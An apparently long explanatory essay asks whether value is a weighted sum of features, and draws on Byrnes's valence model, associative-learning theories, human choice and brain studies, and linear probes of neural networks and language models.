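In 2023, Byrnes answered that "Hamas as the subject of my righteous indignation" is its own concept, which can have strongly positive valence even though plain "Hamas" has negative valence. He still held that valence is roughly linear over concepts, but added that concepts can be "much more complex and subtle" than his examples suggest.

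People seem to have some concepts like this. Elsewhere in the post, Byrnes describes a smoker who wants to quit. The idea of smoking right now has positive valence for the smoker, while the idea of their own urge to smoke has negative valence. The second idea contains the first, but the smoker has a separate feeling about each, and we could describe them this way even if we weren't trying to defend a linear model. "Revenge", "relief" and "rescue" are also ordinary concepts that combine something bad with a response to it.

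A commenter on the post objected that Byrnes had answered a counterexample by constructing, after the fact, a new family of concepts that fits the linear model better. The commenter also said Byrnes had given little reason to expect that a suitable family will always exist, and asked him to explain how a privileged set of concepts arises in a given person, so that it could account for that person's valences.

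The objection is sound, because the 2023 answer doesn't limit the concepts we can posit, so a non-linear preference can always be absorbed into one. Whether or not someone enjoys the thought of fighting a group, their reaction can't count against the theory. If they enjoy it, we can credit them with a positive concept of the group as the subject of their indignation, and if they don't, we can say they lack that concept.

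The answer also weakens the rule of thumb that made concept valence useful. If someone dislikes X, we can no longer infer that they will dislike a plan that involves X, because the plan might activate a different concept with the opposite valence. Byrnes concedes that the word "involves" in his rule hides a lot of complexity.

Separate concepts also don't explain why the two valences change together. If someone makes peace with an old enemy, they come to like the enemy more and the thought of fighting them less, often at the same time. Two independent weights need not change together. Byrnes says that things that go together tend to acquire similar valence, which would even work against this pattern. If thinking "the strike is about to end" regularly reminds someone of the strike, the good news should gradually become less pleasant. If the linear model is right, something must counteract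 this effect.

### A weaker claim

Byrnes replied that he had deliberately not justified the linear model, so the commenter had every right to be sceptical. He added that the rest of the series hardly relies on it, except for a discussion of brainstorming in the next post. He expected a weaker claim to be enough there, such as that valence can be approximately linear under certain circumstances.

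In an example from *Valence & Normativity*, someone imagines eating a sandwich for dinner and likes the idea. They then think of walking to a place called Saul's and eating a sandwich there. This more concrete thought will probably have positive valence too, because it overlaps with the first one, so they are likely to get up and go. This only requires the sandwich to contribute positively to ordinary plans for getting one. It doesn't matter that it fails to do so in the thought "Saul's has stopped selling sandwiches".

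The weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it has little content until someone specifies the circumstances, because almost any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range. One option would be to limit the claim to thoughts in which a person gets, does or experiences the things they are thinking of, and to exclude thoughts in which those things end, turn out to be false or meet with opposition. This would give the claim some content, because researchers could check whether a sentence qualifies without first asking how anyone feels about it. But it would also exclude much of what people care about, including most of politics and medicine.

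### A linear guess that innate drives can override

Byrnes states his linear model for valence in general, but someone could also defend a narrower version in which only the valence guess is linear. In his account, the guess is the valence that the brain has learned to predict for a thought. The actual valence, which determines whether the thought stays, can differ because innate drives can override the guess.

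The distinction comes from his older model of the brain. *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, a post in his introductory series on brain-like AI, describes a circuit that switches between two modes. In "defer-to-predictor mode", the brain adopts the predictor's guess as the actual value. In "override mode", innate circuits supply a different value. Override mode is rarer, but it determines what the brain learns, because the guess then moves towards the value supplied. When the brain adopts its own guess, there is no error to correct, so the guess doesn't change.

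With a linear guess, this gives a rule for valence with two cases:

- actual valence = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, when no innate drive overrides the guess
- actual valence = whatever the innate circuits set, when one does

Even if the valence guess is exactly linear over concepts, the actual valence is not, because the brain sometimes overrides the guess. Byrnes gives an example from a laboratory experiment. An animal may have a negative valence guess for a situation that leads to a salty taste, because it has learned to expect something bad. If its body then runs short of salt, innate circuits can override the guess and make the same situation attractive. The value of the salt depends on the state of the body, which is an interaction. If actual valence had to be linear over concepts, the animal would need a compound concept like "salt when I'm short of salt" that already had the right valence.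 It doesn't need one if only the guess has to be linear, because the override supplies the interaction.

The same idea could explain why people like the thought of fighting a group they hate. Byrnes includes revenge among the things innate social drives are about. If the thought of fighting the group triggers such a drive, the thought's actual valence can be positive even though the valences of its concepts add up to a negative number. If the drive responds more strongly the more someone hates the group, this would also explain why hatred makes the thought more attractive.

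However, this explanation works best for the first few overrides, because each one also trains the guess. After enough overrides, the guess for "fighting them" should itself become positive. A linear guess can change this way only if some concept is active when the person thinks of fighting this group and inactive when they think of fighting a friend. That concept would have to be something like "the group as the subject of my indignation", which again raises the commenter's question of where such concepts come from.

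Eating when hungry raises the same difficulty. Byrnes gives it as an example of something that is good because of innate drives, and its value depends on an interaction between eating and hunger. A guess that adds one valence for "eating" to another for "hunger" can't represent that interaction, however often innate drives correct it. The brain needs either a compound concept or an override at every meal.

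### When something bad doesn't happen

The override explanation doesn't easily account for thoughts about the absence of something bad. For example, a driver who leaves work early to avoid traffic likes the plan, even though they hate traffic and have it in mind. Nothing painful or delicious is happening at that moment, so it isn't obvious which innate drive would cause the override.

In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes grants that if the thought of a bad future has negative valence, a person may stop thinking about it instead of planning to prevent it. But people can sometimes get around this by turning "avoiding X" into "seeking not-X". Someone who is put off by the idea of their enemies winning a war can think of those enemies being defeated, which is motivating, and can then make plans without their brain discarding each one. The driver can similarly think about an open road or being home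 by six.

Reframing keeps the guess linear, because the new thought no longer contains the disliked concept. It also implies, as a simple sum over words like "traffic" would, that a plan should appeal more when someone describes it as "a clear road home" than as "avoiding the traffic". This may often be true, but the thought of missing a train motivates many people to leave on time.

Reframing also works only if a suitable positive concept is available. "An open road" is a familiar idea with pleasant associations. It is less clear what someone should picture to look forward to a year without a tax audit. If the brain has to form a new concept, "no audit", and give it positive valence, this is absorption again, and it leaves open how the brain learns the right weight for that concept.

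### What could count against the narrower claim

Byrnes's own claim is about the valence of thoughts in general. Limiting linearity to the valence guess gives researchers something more definite to look for, because the guess is a quantity that the striatum should be computing. If researchers could measure the guess separately from the actual valence, they could check whether it is a weighted sum of the concepts active in the cortex.

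The narrower claim doesn't cover everything people want. Cravings that depend on the state of the body, and perhaps the appeal of revenge, fall partly outside the linear part. The claim is also hard to test from choices alone, since an override could explain any choice that doesn't fit a sum.

But overrides can account for fewer non-linear preferences than extra concepts can. According to Byrnes, innate drives are "little machines built by the genome", whereas a person learns concepts like "mortgage". No gene specifies a response to mortgages, so a drive can respond to a thought about one only through something it can detect, such as a sign that pain or food is coming. Overrides are therefore a poor explanation for strong interactions between learned concepts that barely involve any innate drive. Left and right shoes are an example, since it would be strange if people had an innate drive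 to complete pairs. A defender of the narrower claim has to return to the 2023 answer and say that people have a concept of a pair with its own valence, which is entirely believable for shoes.

Byrnes has chosen not to fill this gap. He wrote in 2023 that he didn't know the "gory details" of how concepts work and wouldn't publish them if he did, because he thinks they would greatly help people build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) but only marginally help make it safe. He told the commenter that he would discuss the subject freely once somebody else had published a correct model of concepts in the cortex. His caution may be justified, but without an account of how concepts form, readers can't predict someone's valences in advance. The best available evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers choose the features themselves and observe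 whether animals and people add them up.

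## Do animals and people add up features or learn combinations?

In a conditioning experiment, an animal learns that one event predicts another, for example that food follows a light. The experimenter chooses the lights and tones, which psychologists call cues, and so knows the features of every trial before the animal responds. This makes it harder for a theorist to explain the response by adding a feature afterward, as they could by crediting a person with a new concept after hearing how that person feels about something.

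Theories of what animals learn in these experiments fall into two groups, which *Indicators of Early and Late Processing Reveal the Importance of Within-Trial-Time* calls elemental and configural. In an elemental theory, the animal learns a value for each cue, and its response to several cues at once depends only on those values. In a configural theory, the animal learns a value for the whole set of cues, whatever each cue signifies on its own.

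In the simplest elemental theory, value is a weighted sum of the cues. This fails as a general account because animals and people can learn values that no such sum fits. Adding combinations of cues to the list of features solves this problem, but makes the theory hard to tell apart from a configural one.

### Cues that share one error

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known elemental rule in 1972. Each cue i has an associative strength Vᵢ, which is its weight. The animal's expectation on a trial is the sum of the strengths of the cues present, V_total, and after the trial each of those cues changes by

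ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − V_total)

Here λ is the strength the outcome can support, for example 1 for food and 0 for no food. αᵢ depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome. The part in brackets is the error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected.

All the cues present share this error, which explains an effect called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that food follows a light, so the light's strength is 1. The experimenter then adds a tone, and food follows the light and tone together. The rat already expects food because of the light, so the error is 0 and the tone gains no strength. If each cue had its own error, the tone's strength would rise to 1 as well. Animals do show blocking, which is good evidence that they combine the predictions of separate cues before they learn from the result.

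### Food after either cue but not after both

In negative patterning, food follows cue A alone and cue B alone, but not A and B together. A learner that only adds up the strengths of separate cues can't solve this task. Each cue needs a strength of 1 to predict food on its own, so the learner predicts 2 for the pair when the correct value is 0.

If the three kinds of trial are equally common and the strengths of all cues change slowly at the same rate, the Rescorla–Wagner rule settles on a strength of about 1/3 for each cue. The expectation for the pair is then about 2/3, so the animal should respond most strongly on the only trials without food, but animals can learn to respond least strongly on those trials.

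A common remedy is to add a "unique cue", a third feature that is present only when A and B occur together, as if the pair had a look or sound of its own. Strengths of 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for the unique cue fit all three outcomes. The unique cue is the product of A and B, so adding it absorbs the interaction between them into a feature.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule can produce these strengths on its own. On trials with both cues and no food, A, B and the unique cue all lose strength. A and B regain it on trials where each appears alone with food, but the unique cue never occurs with food, so its strength keeps falling until it reaches −2.

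The unique cue is also more than a redescription of what the animal did, because it follows the same learning rule as every other cue. Its weight starts at 0 and takes time to fall, so the model predicts that animals will at first respond more to the pair than to either cue alone, and only later respond less. An experiment could contradict that prediction. Using the finished value function as its own feature yields no similar prediction.

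### When no single cue helps

Another task, the biconditional discrimination, presents four cues in pairs. Food follows A with Y and B with X, but not A with X or B with Y, so each cue occurs with food half the time. The two rewarded pairs contain the same four cues as the two unrewarded pairs, so a weighted sum of the cues must give both sets the same total. If food counts as 1 and no food as 0, the correct totals are 2 and 0, so no weighted sum of the cues can predict the food correctly.

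*Asymptotic values of solutions to a periodic linear difference equation modeling discrimination training* (2026) works out what three models predict after long training. Under the plain Rescorla–Wagner rule, the expectation for both unrewarded pairs settles at λ/2, halfway between the correct values for food (λ) and no food (0), and the expectation for the rewarded pairs depends on the learning rates. The other two models, one of them a configural model by John Pearce, reach the correct values for all the pairs.

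Rats can solve a larger version of this problem. *Diminished acquired equivalence yet good discrimination performance in older participants* describes an experiment by Honey and Ward-Robinson in which rats heard a tone or a clicker in four differently decorated boxes. Food followed only the tone in two of the boxes and only the clicker in the other two. Neither the sound nor the box alone predicted food, but the rats learned when to approach the place where food arrived.

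Eight features, one for each combination of box and sound, are enough to fit what the animals learned. But a further stage of training produced results that models with these eight features did not predict. The experiments study "acquired equivalence", in which an animal learns to treat two things as alike because they had the same consequences. Two of the boxes would share a feature like "the tone means food here", but the eight separate combinations include no such feature. So a set of features can fit every value an animal has learned and still poorly describe how the animal represents the task.

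### Whole patterns are features too

According to *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning and a comparison of associative models*, Pearce's 1987 theory gives each different pattern of cues its own unit, and these units, rather than the individual cues, become associated with outcomes. The animal's expectation is a weighted sum of the associative strengths of all the patterns it knows.

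The weights in that sum are similarities. Pearce calculates the similarity of two patterns by multiplying the share of each that they have in common. Cue A makes up all of the pattern A and half of the pattern AB, so their similarity is 1 × ½ = ½. A and B have nothing in common, so their similarity is 0. In negative patterning, the pattern strengths settle at 2 for A, 2 for B and −2 for AB. The expectation for A alone is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1, and for AB it is −2 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 0, as required.

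This is also linear in a suitable set of features, although it looks very different from adding up cues. The set has one feature for every ordered pair of cues, including each cue paired with itself. In a pattern of n cues, a feature is 1/n if both of its cues are present and 0 otherwise. For A alone, AA is 1 and the rest are 0. For the pattern AB, the features AA, AB, BA and BB are all ½. With weights of 1 on AA and BB and −1 on AB and BA, the weighted sum is 1 for A alone, 1 for B alone and 0 for AB.

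Learning is also the same in both versions if the learning rate is the same for all cues. In Pearce's theory, a trial with one pattern changes the expectation for another in proportion to their similarity. In the feature version, the change is proportional to the sum of the products of their feature values. If two patterns have n and m cues and share c of them, the similarity and the sum both equal c²/(nm). Applying the Rescorla–Wagner rule to these features therefore gives the same expectations as Pearce's theory on every trial.

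The same mathematical method can cover both kinds of theory. In *Studying associative learning without solving learning equations*, Ghirlanda (2018) calculates, without simulating the learning, the strengths that cues reach. The method works for the Rescorla–Wagner model, Pearce's configural model and the "replaced elements" model, in which a cue activates partly different elements when other cues are present.

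Experiments can still distinguish one feature list from another. The predictions below from the three models assume the same learning rate for every cue, including the unique cue. A plus sign means food follows, and a minus sign means it doesn't.

| Training | Test | Sum of cues | Sum with a unique cue | Pearce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+, B+ | A and B together | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A+ | A with a new cue B | 1 | 1 | ½ |
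| AB+ | A alone | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |
| A+, B+, AB− | A and B together | ⅔ | 0 | 0 |

Negative patterning rules out only the plain sum. To decide between the remaining two models, an experimenter can train the cues separately and then present them together for the first time. An animal that responds much more to the pair than to either cue is adding up the cues, and one that responds about equally is behaving as Pearce predicted. The experimenter can also add an unfamiliar cue to a familiar one, which should halve the animal's expectation under Pearce's theory and leave it unchanged under the other two models.

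Such tests haven't consistently favored one theory. Animals and people seem to treat cues separately in some tasks and as wholes in others. Theorists have also made elemental models more flexible. The psychologist Justin Harris built one that explains negative patterning and biconditional discriminations, which many researchers had thought no elemental model could do. He also uses it to explain Rescorla's findings on how cues with different histories gain strength when trained together.

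The labels "elemental" and "configural" are therefore a poor guide to whether value is linear. The important differences between models are which features they include, how those features change when other cues are present, and how fast the models learn about each feature.

### Predicting the weather from two symbols

People also learn combinations, sometimes even when the task doesn't require it. In *More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2018), Duncan, Doll and colleagues asked 26 people to predict sun or rain from pairs of symbols while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Each person did 240 trials of each of two versions of the task. Both versions used four symbols, which made six possible pairs.

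In the "separable" version, the chance of sun was 0.8 for AB, 0.7 for AC, 0.3 for BD, 0.2 for CD, and 0.5 for AD and BC. A weighted sum fits all six numbers exactly, with weights of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0 for D. In the "inseparable" version, the chance of sun was 0.8 for AB and CD, 0.2 for AC and BD, and 0.5 for AD and BC. Each symbol went with sun half the time, so a weighted sum over symbols could do no better than chance.

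The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices to estimate how much they relied on past experience with the exact pair of symbols and how much on experience with each symbol. In the inseparable task, 25 of the 26 participants relied more on pairs. By the end, participants chose the more likely weather on 76% of trials.

In the separable task, where adding would have been enough, about half the participants still relied more on pairs, although the instructions had told them to use the individual symbols. They were about as accurate as everyone else, and the group reached 80% accuracy by the end. People who relied on pairs were slower, averaging 1,163 milliseconds per correct choice, compared with 1,013 for those who relied on single symbols.

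People may have relied on pairs because it's easy to remember values for only six of them, not because people are poor at adding. With 20 symbols there would be 190 pairs, and a person who relied on pairs would have no value for one they hadn't seen. The preference for pairs also wasn't a stable trait, since how much someone relied on pairs in one version barely predicted how much they did in the other (a correlation of 0.07).

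The brain scans suggest that the features for combinations come from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Activity at the front of the hippocampus was higher when choices in the separable task reflected pairs. In both versions, people who relied more on pairs also had more closely linked activity in the hippocampus and the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in learning from reward. Duncan and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus represents the combination and the striatum helps connect it with the outcome.

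This would fit the view that the striatum takes a weighted sum of its inputs from the rest of the brain, as in Byrnes's model of valence. But the scans can't show whether the last step is a sum, and several of the results were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

*Hippocampal pattern separation supports reinforcement learning* (Ballard, Wagner and McClure, 2019) gives further evidence that the hippocampus is involved in learning combinations. In the study's task, AB and C led to reward but B and AC did not. A weighted sum can't fit this, because A would need a weight of +1 to account for the reward when it is added to B, and −1 to account for the lack of reward when it is added to C. Patterns of hippocampal activity represented the combinations separately from their parts.

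Kumaran, Hassabis and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*, found that patients with hippocampal damage were impaired at learning outcomes that depended on specific combinations, whether or not the combinations involved places. Damage is better evidence than a brain scan that a region is needed for a task, although it seldom affects only one region.

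### Damage that spares adding

*A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison* (Pelletier and Fellows, 2019) looked at a later stage, when people choose between objects whose values they have already learned. Many researchers believe that the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, combines the values of an object's attributes into one overall value. If so, damage there should make it hard to add up those values.

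They tested 12 people with damage in this area, 12 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 24 healthy people of similar age and education. The objects were "fribbles", invented shapes with a body and four appendages. Participants watched mock auctions in which fribbles sold for different prices, and kept watching until they could reliably pick the more valuable of two. They then chose fribbles for an inventory that the experimenters would convert into real money.

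In one condition, the price depended on the combination of two appendages, while in the other, each appendage had its own price. Participants learned these prices one at a time, with the rest of the fribble faded out, and then chose between complete fribbles.

People with ventromedial damage made worse choices when value depended on the combination, but chose normally when they could use the separate prices. They could tell fribbles apart, including ones that differed only in a combination, and they remembered prices over a ten-minute delay, so poor vision or a general memory failure is unlikely to explain their worse choices. But everyone did the combination task first, so practice may have made the separate-price task easier.

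The result is evidence against the idea that the ventromedial frontal lobe is the only place where the brain adds up attributes, but not against linear valuation in general. If value is a weighted sum over both individual appendages and combinations of them, damage that removes or weakens the combination features would have the same effect.

The normal performance in the second condition is also limited evidence that participants added the two prices. Any rule that gave the prices equal weight when combining them would have ranked the fribbles the same way. In half of the trials, the two fribbles differed in only one appendage, so participants did not need to add anything.

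### Choosing without computing a total

Even when choices fit a weighted sum perfectly, the brain may never compute the total for either option. Suppose the flat buyer compares two flats by noting that one is 10 m² larger and has a commute 15 minutes longer. Weighing these two differences gives 0.1 × 10 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.25 in favour of the larger flat, without a score for either. In general,

W·F(x) − W·F(y) = w₁[f₁(x) − f₁(y)] + … + wₙ[fₙ(x) − fₙ(y)]

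Someone who compares options one attribute at a time in this way makes the same choices as someone who scores each option and picks the one with the higher score.

Monkeys seem to choose by comparing options one attribute at a time. In *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons*, macaques chose between options whose attributes appeared as bars on a screen. They tended to look back and forth between bars for the same attribute, especially when the options were close in value. If they had scored each option in turn, they would probably have looked at all the bars of one option before moving to the next.

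*Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (August 2025) found something similar in single neurons. Researchers have often reported that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode the overall value of an option. In this study, the neurons encoded the value of the attribute the monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other attributes. The study suggests that some earlier signals of overall value may have been signals of single attributes, because an option with one good attribute tends to have a higher overall value.

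If this is right, this part of the brain may not contain a single quantity V, but the weighted sum could still describe the monkey's preferences accurately. Comparing attributes separately makes interactions harder to take into account, because when attributes interact, the importance of a difference in one may depend on the level of another. For example, a buyer who gives 15 extra minutes of commuting the same weight in every pair of flats ignores whether either has room for a desk, which could make the commute matter less by allowing work from home.

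### Predicting which paintings people like

Paintings are a harder test than symbols and fribbles, which have few features, all known to the experimenter. Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020) tested how well a weighted sum of features could predict how much people like paintings, in *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*. Seven people in a laboratory each rated 1,001 paintings on a four-point scale, and 1,359 people online rated about 60 each.

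Software measured "low-level" features of each painting, such as the contrast in hue, the amount of blur and the size of the largest segment. Thirteen people with experience in art judged four "high-level" features: whether the painting was abstract or concrete, still or dynamic, hot or cold, and positive or negative in mood. A statistical method that drops features with little predictive value then kept nine low-level features and all four high-level ones.

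A weighted sum of these 13 features predicted people's ratings significantly better than chance, even with weights fitted to other people. Weights fitted to the laboratory participants also predicted the online participants' ratings. The low-level features alone were enough for significant predictions, but adding the high-level ones improved them. Fitting weights to each person separately showed that individuals differ in what they like.

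Iigaya and colleagues point out that the features themselves may be non-linear functions of the image. Finding the largest segment of a painting takes a fairly complicated computation, and a person has to look at the whole picture to judge whether it is dynamic. Most of the complexity is therefore in F.

A follow-up, *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2023), compared the linear model with a neural network. The researchers scanned six people while each rated 1,000 paintings over four days. They also took a network that already recognised objects in photographs and trained it to predict ratings directly from the images. The network could use interactions that the weighted sum left out, but it predicted the ratings about as well as the weighted sum did. The researchers add that the network might have done better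 with more training.

This comparison is better evidence for approximate linearity than the success of the weighted sum alone, because it gives some idea of how much better a more flexible model could do. In the scans, visual areas represented low-level and high-level features, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose with how much each person liked a painting. We would expect this pattern if the brain extracts features and then combines them, but it doesn't show how the brain combines them.

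Both models also leave part of people's taste unexplained. In Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art*, researcher John O'Doherty says that the unexplained individual part may come from a painting's meaning or a person's past experiences. These influences are also likely to interact with other features. For example, someone might like a muted palette in a picture of a funeral but dislike it in a picture of a carnival.

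Later work suggests that weights carry over to some new images but not to others. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* predicted people's moment-to-moment ratings of the beauty of two films, *Home* and *Loving Vincent*. Models trained on some viewers predicted the ratings of others, and models trained on one film predicted ratings of the other. Predictions across viewers were worse for *Loving Vincent*, the more artistic film.

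By contrast, *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* found that the same features affected preferences differently for fractal images, faces and snack foods. People preferred more saturated colours in faces, but not in fractals or snacks. Hue affected liking only for fractals. A single set of weights on these features can't represent this, so a linear model of all three categories needs compound features such as "saturation, if it's a face" or, equivalently, a separate set of weights for each category.

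### Why good predictions are weak evidence

Psychologists have known for decades that linear models can predict well even when the process behind the data isn't linear. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that a weighted sum of features often predicts outcomes better than expert judgement does, even when the weights aren't optimal. Equal weights may be enough if someone has picked relevant features and knows whether each one is positively or negatively related to the outcome.

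A weighted sum of features can closely approximate values that depend on an interaction between them. Suppose a buyer rates flats for area and daylight, each from 1 to 5, and values each flat at the product of the two ratings. If all 25 combinations are equally common, the best weighted sum is 3 × area + 3 × daylight − 9, which accounts for 90% of the variation in the buyer's values.

The additive model's errors are largest at the extremes. It gives 9 points to a tiny flat with perfect light, which the buyer values at 5, and 21 points to a large flat with perfect light, which the buyer values at 25. If people's ratings vary somewhat from day to day, a researcher could easily mistake the 10% of variance the model leaves unexplained for noise.

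The sum does well here because more daylight is always better, whatever the area. A sum can fail completely when a feature's effect changes direction. For example, if negative patterning also includes trials with neither cue and no food, and all four kinds of trial are equally common, the best weighted sum of A and B gives every trial the same value and explains none of the variation.

A high correlation between a linear model and people's ratings therefore shows mainly that few features reversed their effect across the items tested. To learn whether the underlying process is additive, researchers should test items where a reversal is likely, such as thoughts about a bad thing ending, which were a problem for Byrnes's model.

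The results may also depend on how experimenters design their studies. According to *Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making*, research on choices with several attributes has usually presented them in tables, often as text, and has mostly studied how people combine separate attributes. Other work has used foods or artworks and assumed that people value the elements and then combine them. A table that lists price, size and commute in separate columns encourages people to consider them one by one, so their choices may look more additive than they are elsewhere.

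### Which features were fixed in advance

In the conditioning and symbol tasks, the additive models needed extra features only for the combinations that mattered. The experimenter had decided which cues would appear together, so a theorist could list all the possible pairs before seeing any responses. The theorist can still choose how noticeable each unique cue is and how fast its weight changes. Setting these numbers separately for every experiment makes it possible to fit many different results, so the models are most convincing when one set of numbers predicts several experiments.

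The fribble experiment comes closer to testing whether people add up feature values, because participants learned the price of each appendage before choosing between whole fribbles. The features were fixed, and the choices required participants to use those prices in new combinations. But the experiment couldn't distinguish adding two prices from other ways of combining them.

The painting features were only partly independent of the ratings they were used to predict. Earlier research suggested many of them, and the people who judged the high-level features weren't trying to fit anyone's ratings. But the researchers used the laboratory participants' ratings to choose the final 13 features, so predictions for them are a less independent test than predictions for the online participants. The online test isn't fully independent either, because those participants saw paintings from the same set.

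The linear model included none of the 78 pairwise products of its 13 features. Researchers could add them, fit the larger model to one group of people and paintings, and test it on different people and paintings. If the products hardly improved the predictions, that would be much better evidence that people add up features than a good fit from the sum alone.

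## Is value a linear readout in trained neural networks?

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network, but they can't record every neuron in a person who is judging a painting. A network processes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. In many networks that estimate value, the final layer multiplies each activation it receives by a weight and adds up the results. If those activations are treated as features, the output is linear in them by construction. It is harder to determine whether the output is also a weighted sum of concepts a person would recognise.

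### The last layer

Song, Parr and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Feature Encoding for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the networks used in deep reinforcement learning typically have a linear output layer. We can therefore think of the earlier layers as computing F(x) and the last layer as computing W·F(x).

The earlier layers can compute complicated features because they are not linear. A common type of unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. For the pair of shoes, one such unit can compute max(0, left + right − 1), which equals 1 when both shoes are present and 0 in the other three cases. If the last layer gives this unit a weight of 1, the network's value is linear in its activations but not in the two shoes, because the unit has absorbed the interaction between them.

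We therefore can't infer anything from the linear last layer about what the network has learned to value. An engineer chose that layer before training, and it would be there whether the network learned to add area and daylight or to multiply them. One of the layer's inputs could even be V itself.

### Training a reward model on choices

Reward models, which score outputs, usually have the same structure. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that developers typically take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They train the model on pairs of responses, each labelled with the response people preferred.

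To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(V(x) − V(y)) = σ(W·(F(x) − F(y)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. If two flats both score 4.5, the buyer picks each with probability 0.5. If one gains 10 m² and scores 5.5, the probability of picking it rises to σ(1), or about 0.73. Training adjusts both the weights and the layers that compute F to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the buyer's choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the buyer picks the higher-scoring flat and 1.31 if the buyer picks the other.

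The first equals sign holds for any value function, and only the second requires a linear last layer. The formula depends only on differences in value, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The size of the weights does matter here, though it didn't affect the buyer's ranking. Weights ten times as large would raise the probability of 0.73 to more than 0.9999, so the buyer would almost always make the same choice. The formula also gives each option a single score, so it can't express circular preferences.

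### Comparing linear and non-linear probes

A more informative test uses activations from before the last layer. Researchers keep the network fixed and train a small model, called a probe, to predict some property from these activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, while a non-linear probe is usually a small network. If the linear probe predicts about as well as the non-linear one, later layers can obtain the property by a weighted sum. If only the non-linear probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. But a powerful probe may compute the property from simpler information, so its success doesn't show that the network had computed it.

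An early example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its only input was lists of moves. Linear probes that predicted whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong about 20% of the time, while non-linear probes were wrong less than 2% of the time. The network seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

Later work found that Othello-GPT, which predicts moves for both players, linearly represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move ("my colour"), not whether it is black. Linear probes for this feature were almost perfect. The earlier probes failed because whether a piece is black depends on an interaction between two features. Let m be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The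 piece is black exactly when m·t = 1, and no weighted sum of m and t can represent this.

There was independent evidence for the "my colour" feature, which matters because someone could explain away any failed linear probe by saying it tested for the wrong feature. When researchers shifted the activations along the "my colour" direction for one square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, although this took some tuning and the evidence came from individual examples. The feature is also natural for the task, since a player's legal moves depend on which pieces are their own.

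Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, compared the two kinds of probe in IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Atari games. The measure was R², the share of variation that a probe explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative one is worse than always guessing the average. For the game Breakout, the best layer of each network gave these results:

| Property | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, non-linear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, non-linear |
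|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Zhang concludes that the representations are approximately linear. The paddle's position is weak evidence, because a linear probe can already recover it from the raw pixels. The ball's position is better evidence, because a linear probe on the pixels fails completely. But in one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of −0.27, while the non-linear probe had 0.91. A linear value estimate attached to that layer could make little use of the ball's horizontal position, even though the layer encodes it. In Pong, the linear probe reached 0.95 at the same layer, so whether a linear probe can recover the position depends on the game as well as the layer.

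Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger pushes changed its predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is only weak evidence that the network uses those directions, because a larger push in almost any direction would probably have a larger effect.

Some properties also need more than one direction. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) gives the example of a wave. Its height at any moment is one number, but predicting its next height takes two, because the wave may be rising or falling. Days of the week could work similarly. Suppose a network uses two activations to place the seven days around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A weighted sum of the two activations can rise and fall only once around the circle, so it can favour the weekend over midweek, but not both Tuesday and Saturday over all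 the other days. A later layer would have to compute a feature like "Tuesday or Saturday" before a weighted sum could represent that preference.

### Reading preferences from language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used probes to look for value rather than facts about a game. They showed 23 language models pairs of written outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which outcome each model preferred. They used each model's choices to estimate how much it valued each outcome, which they call the outcome's utility. They then trained linear probes to predict these utilities from the model's activations. In larger models, the probes' predictions explained the choices almost as well as the estimated utilities did.

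On their own, the fitted utilities can't show whether value is linear, because each outcome gets its own number, as in the one-feature-per-situation method. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities in the same way for seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. That is good evidence that the models' stated choices follow a consistent ranking, but the ranking could come from either a linear or a non-linear function of the outcomes' features.

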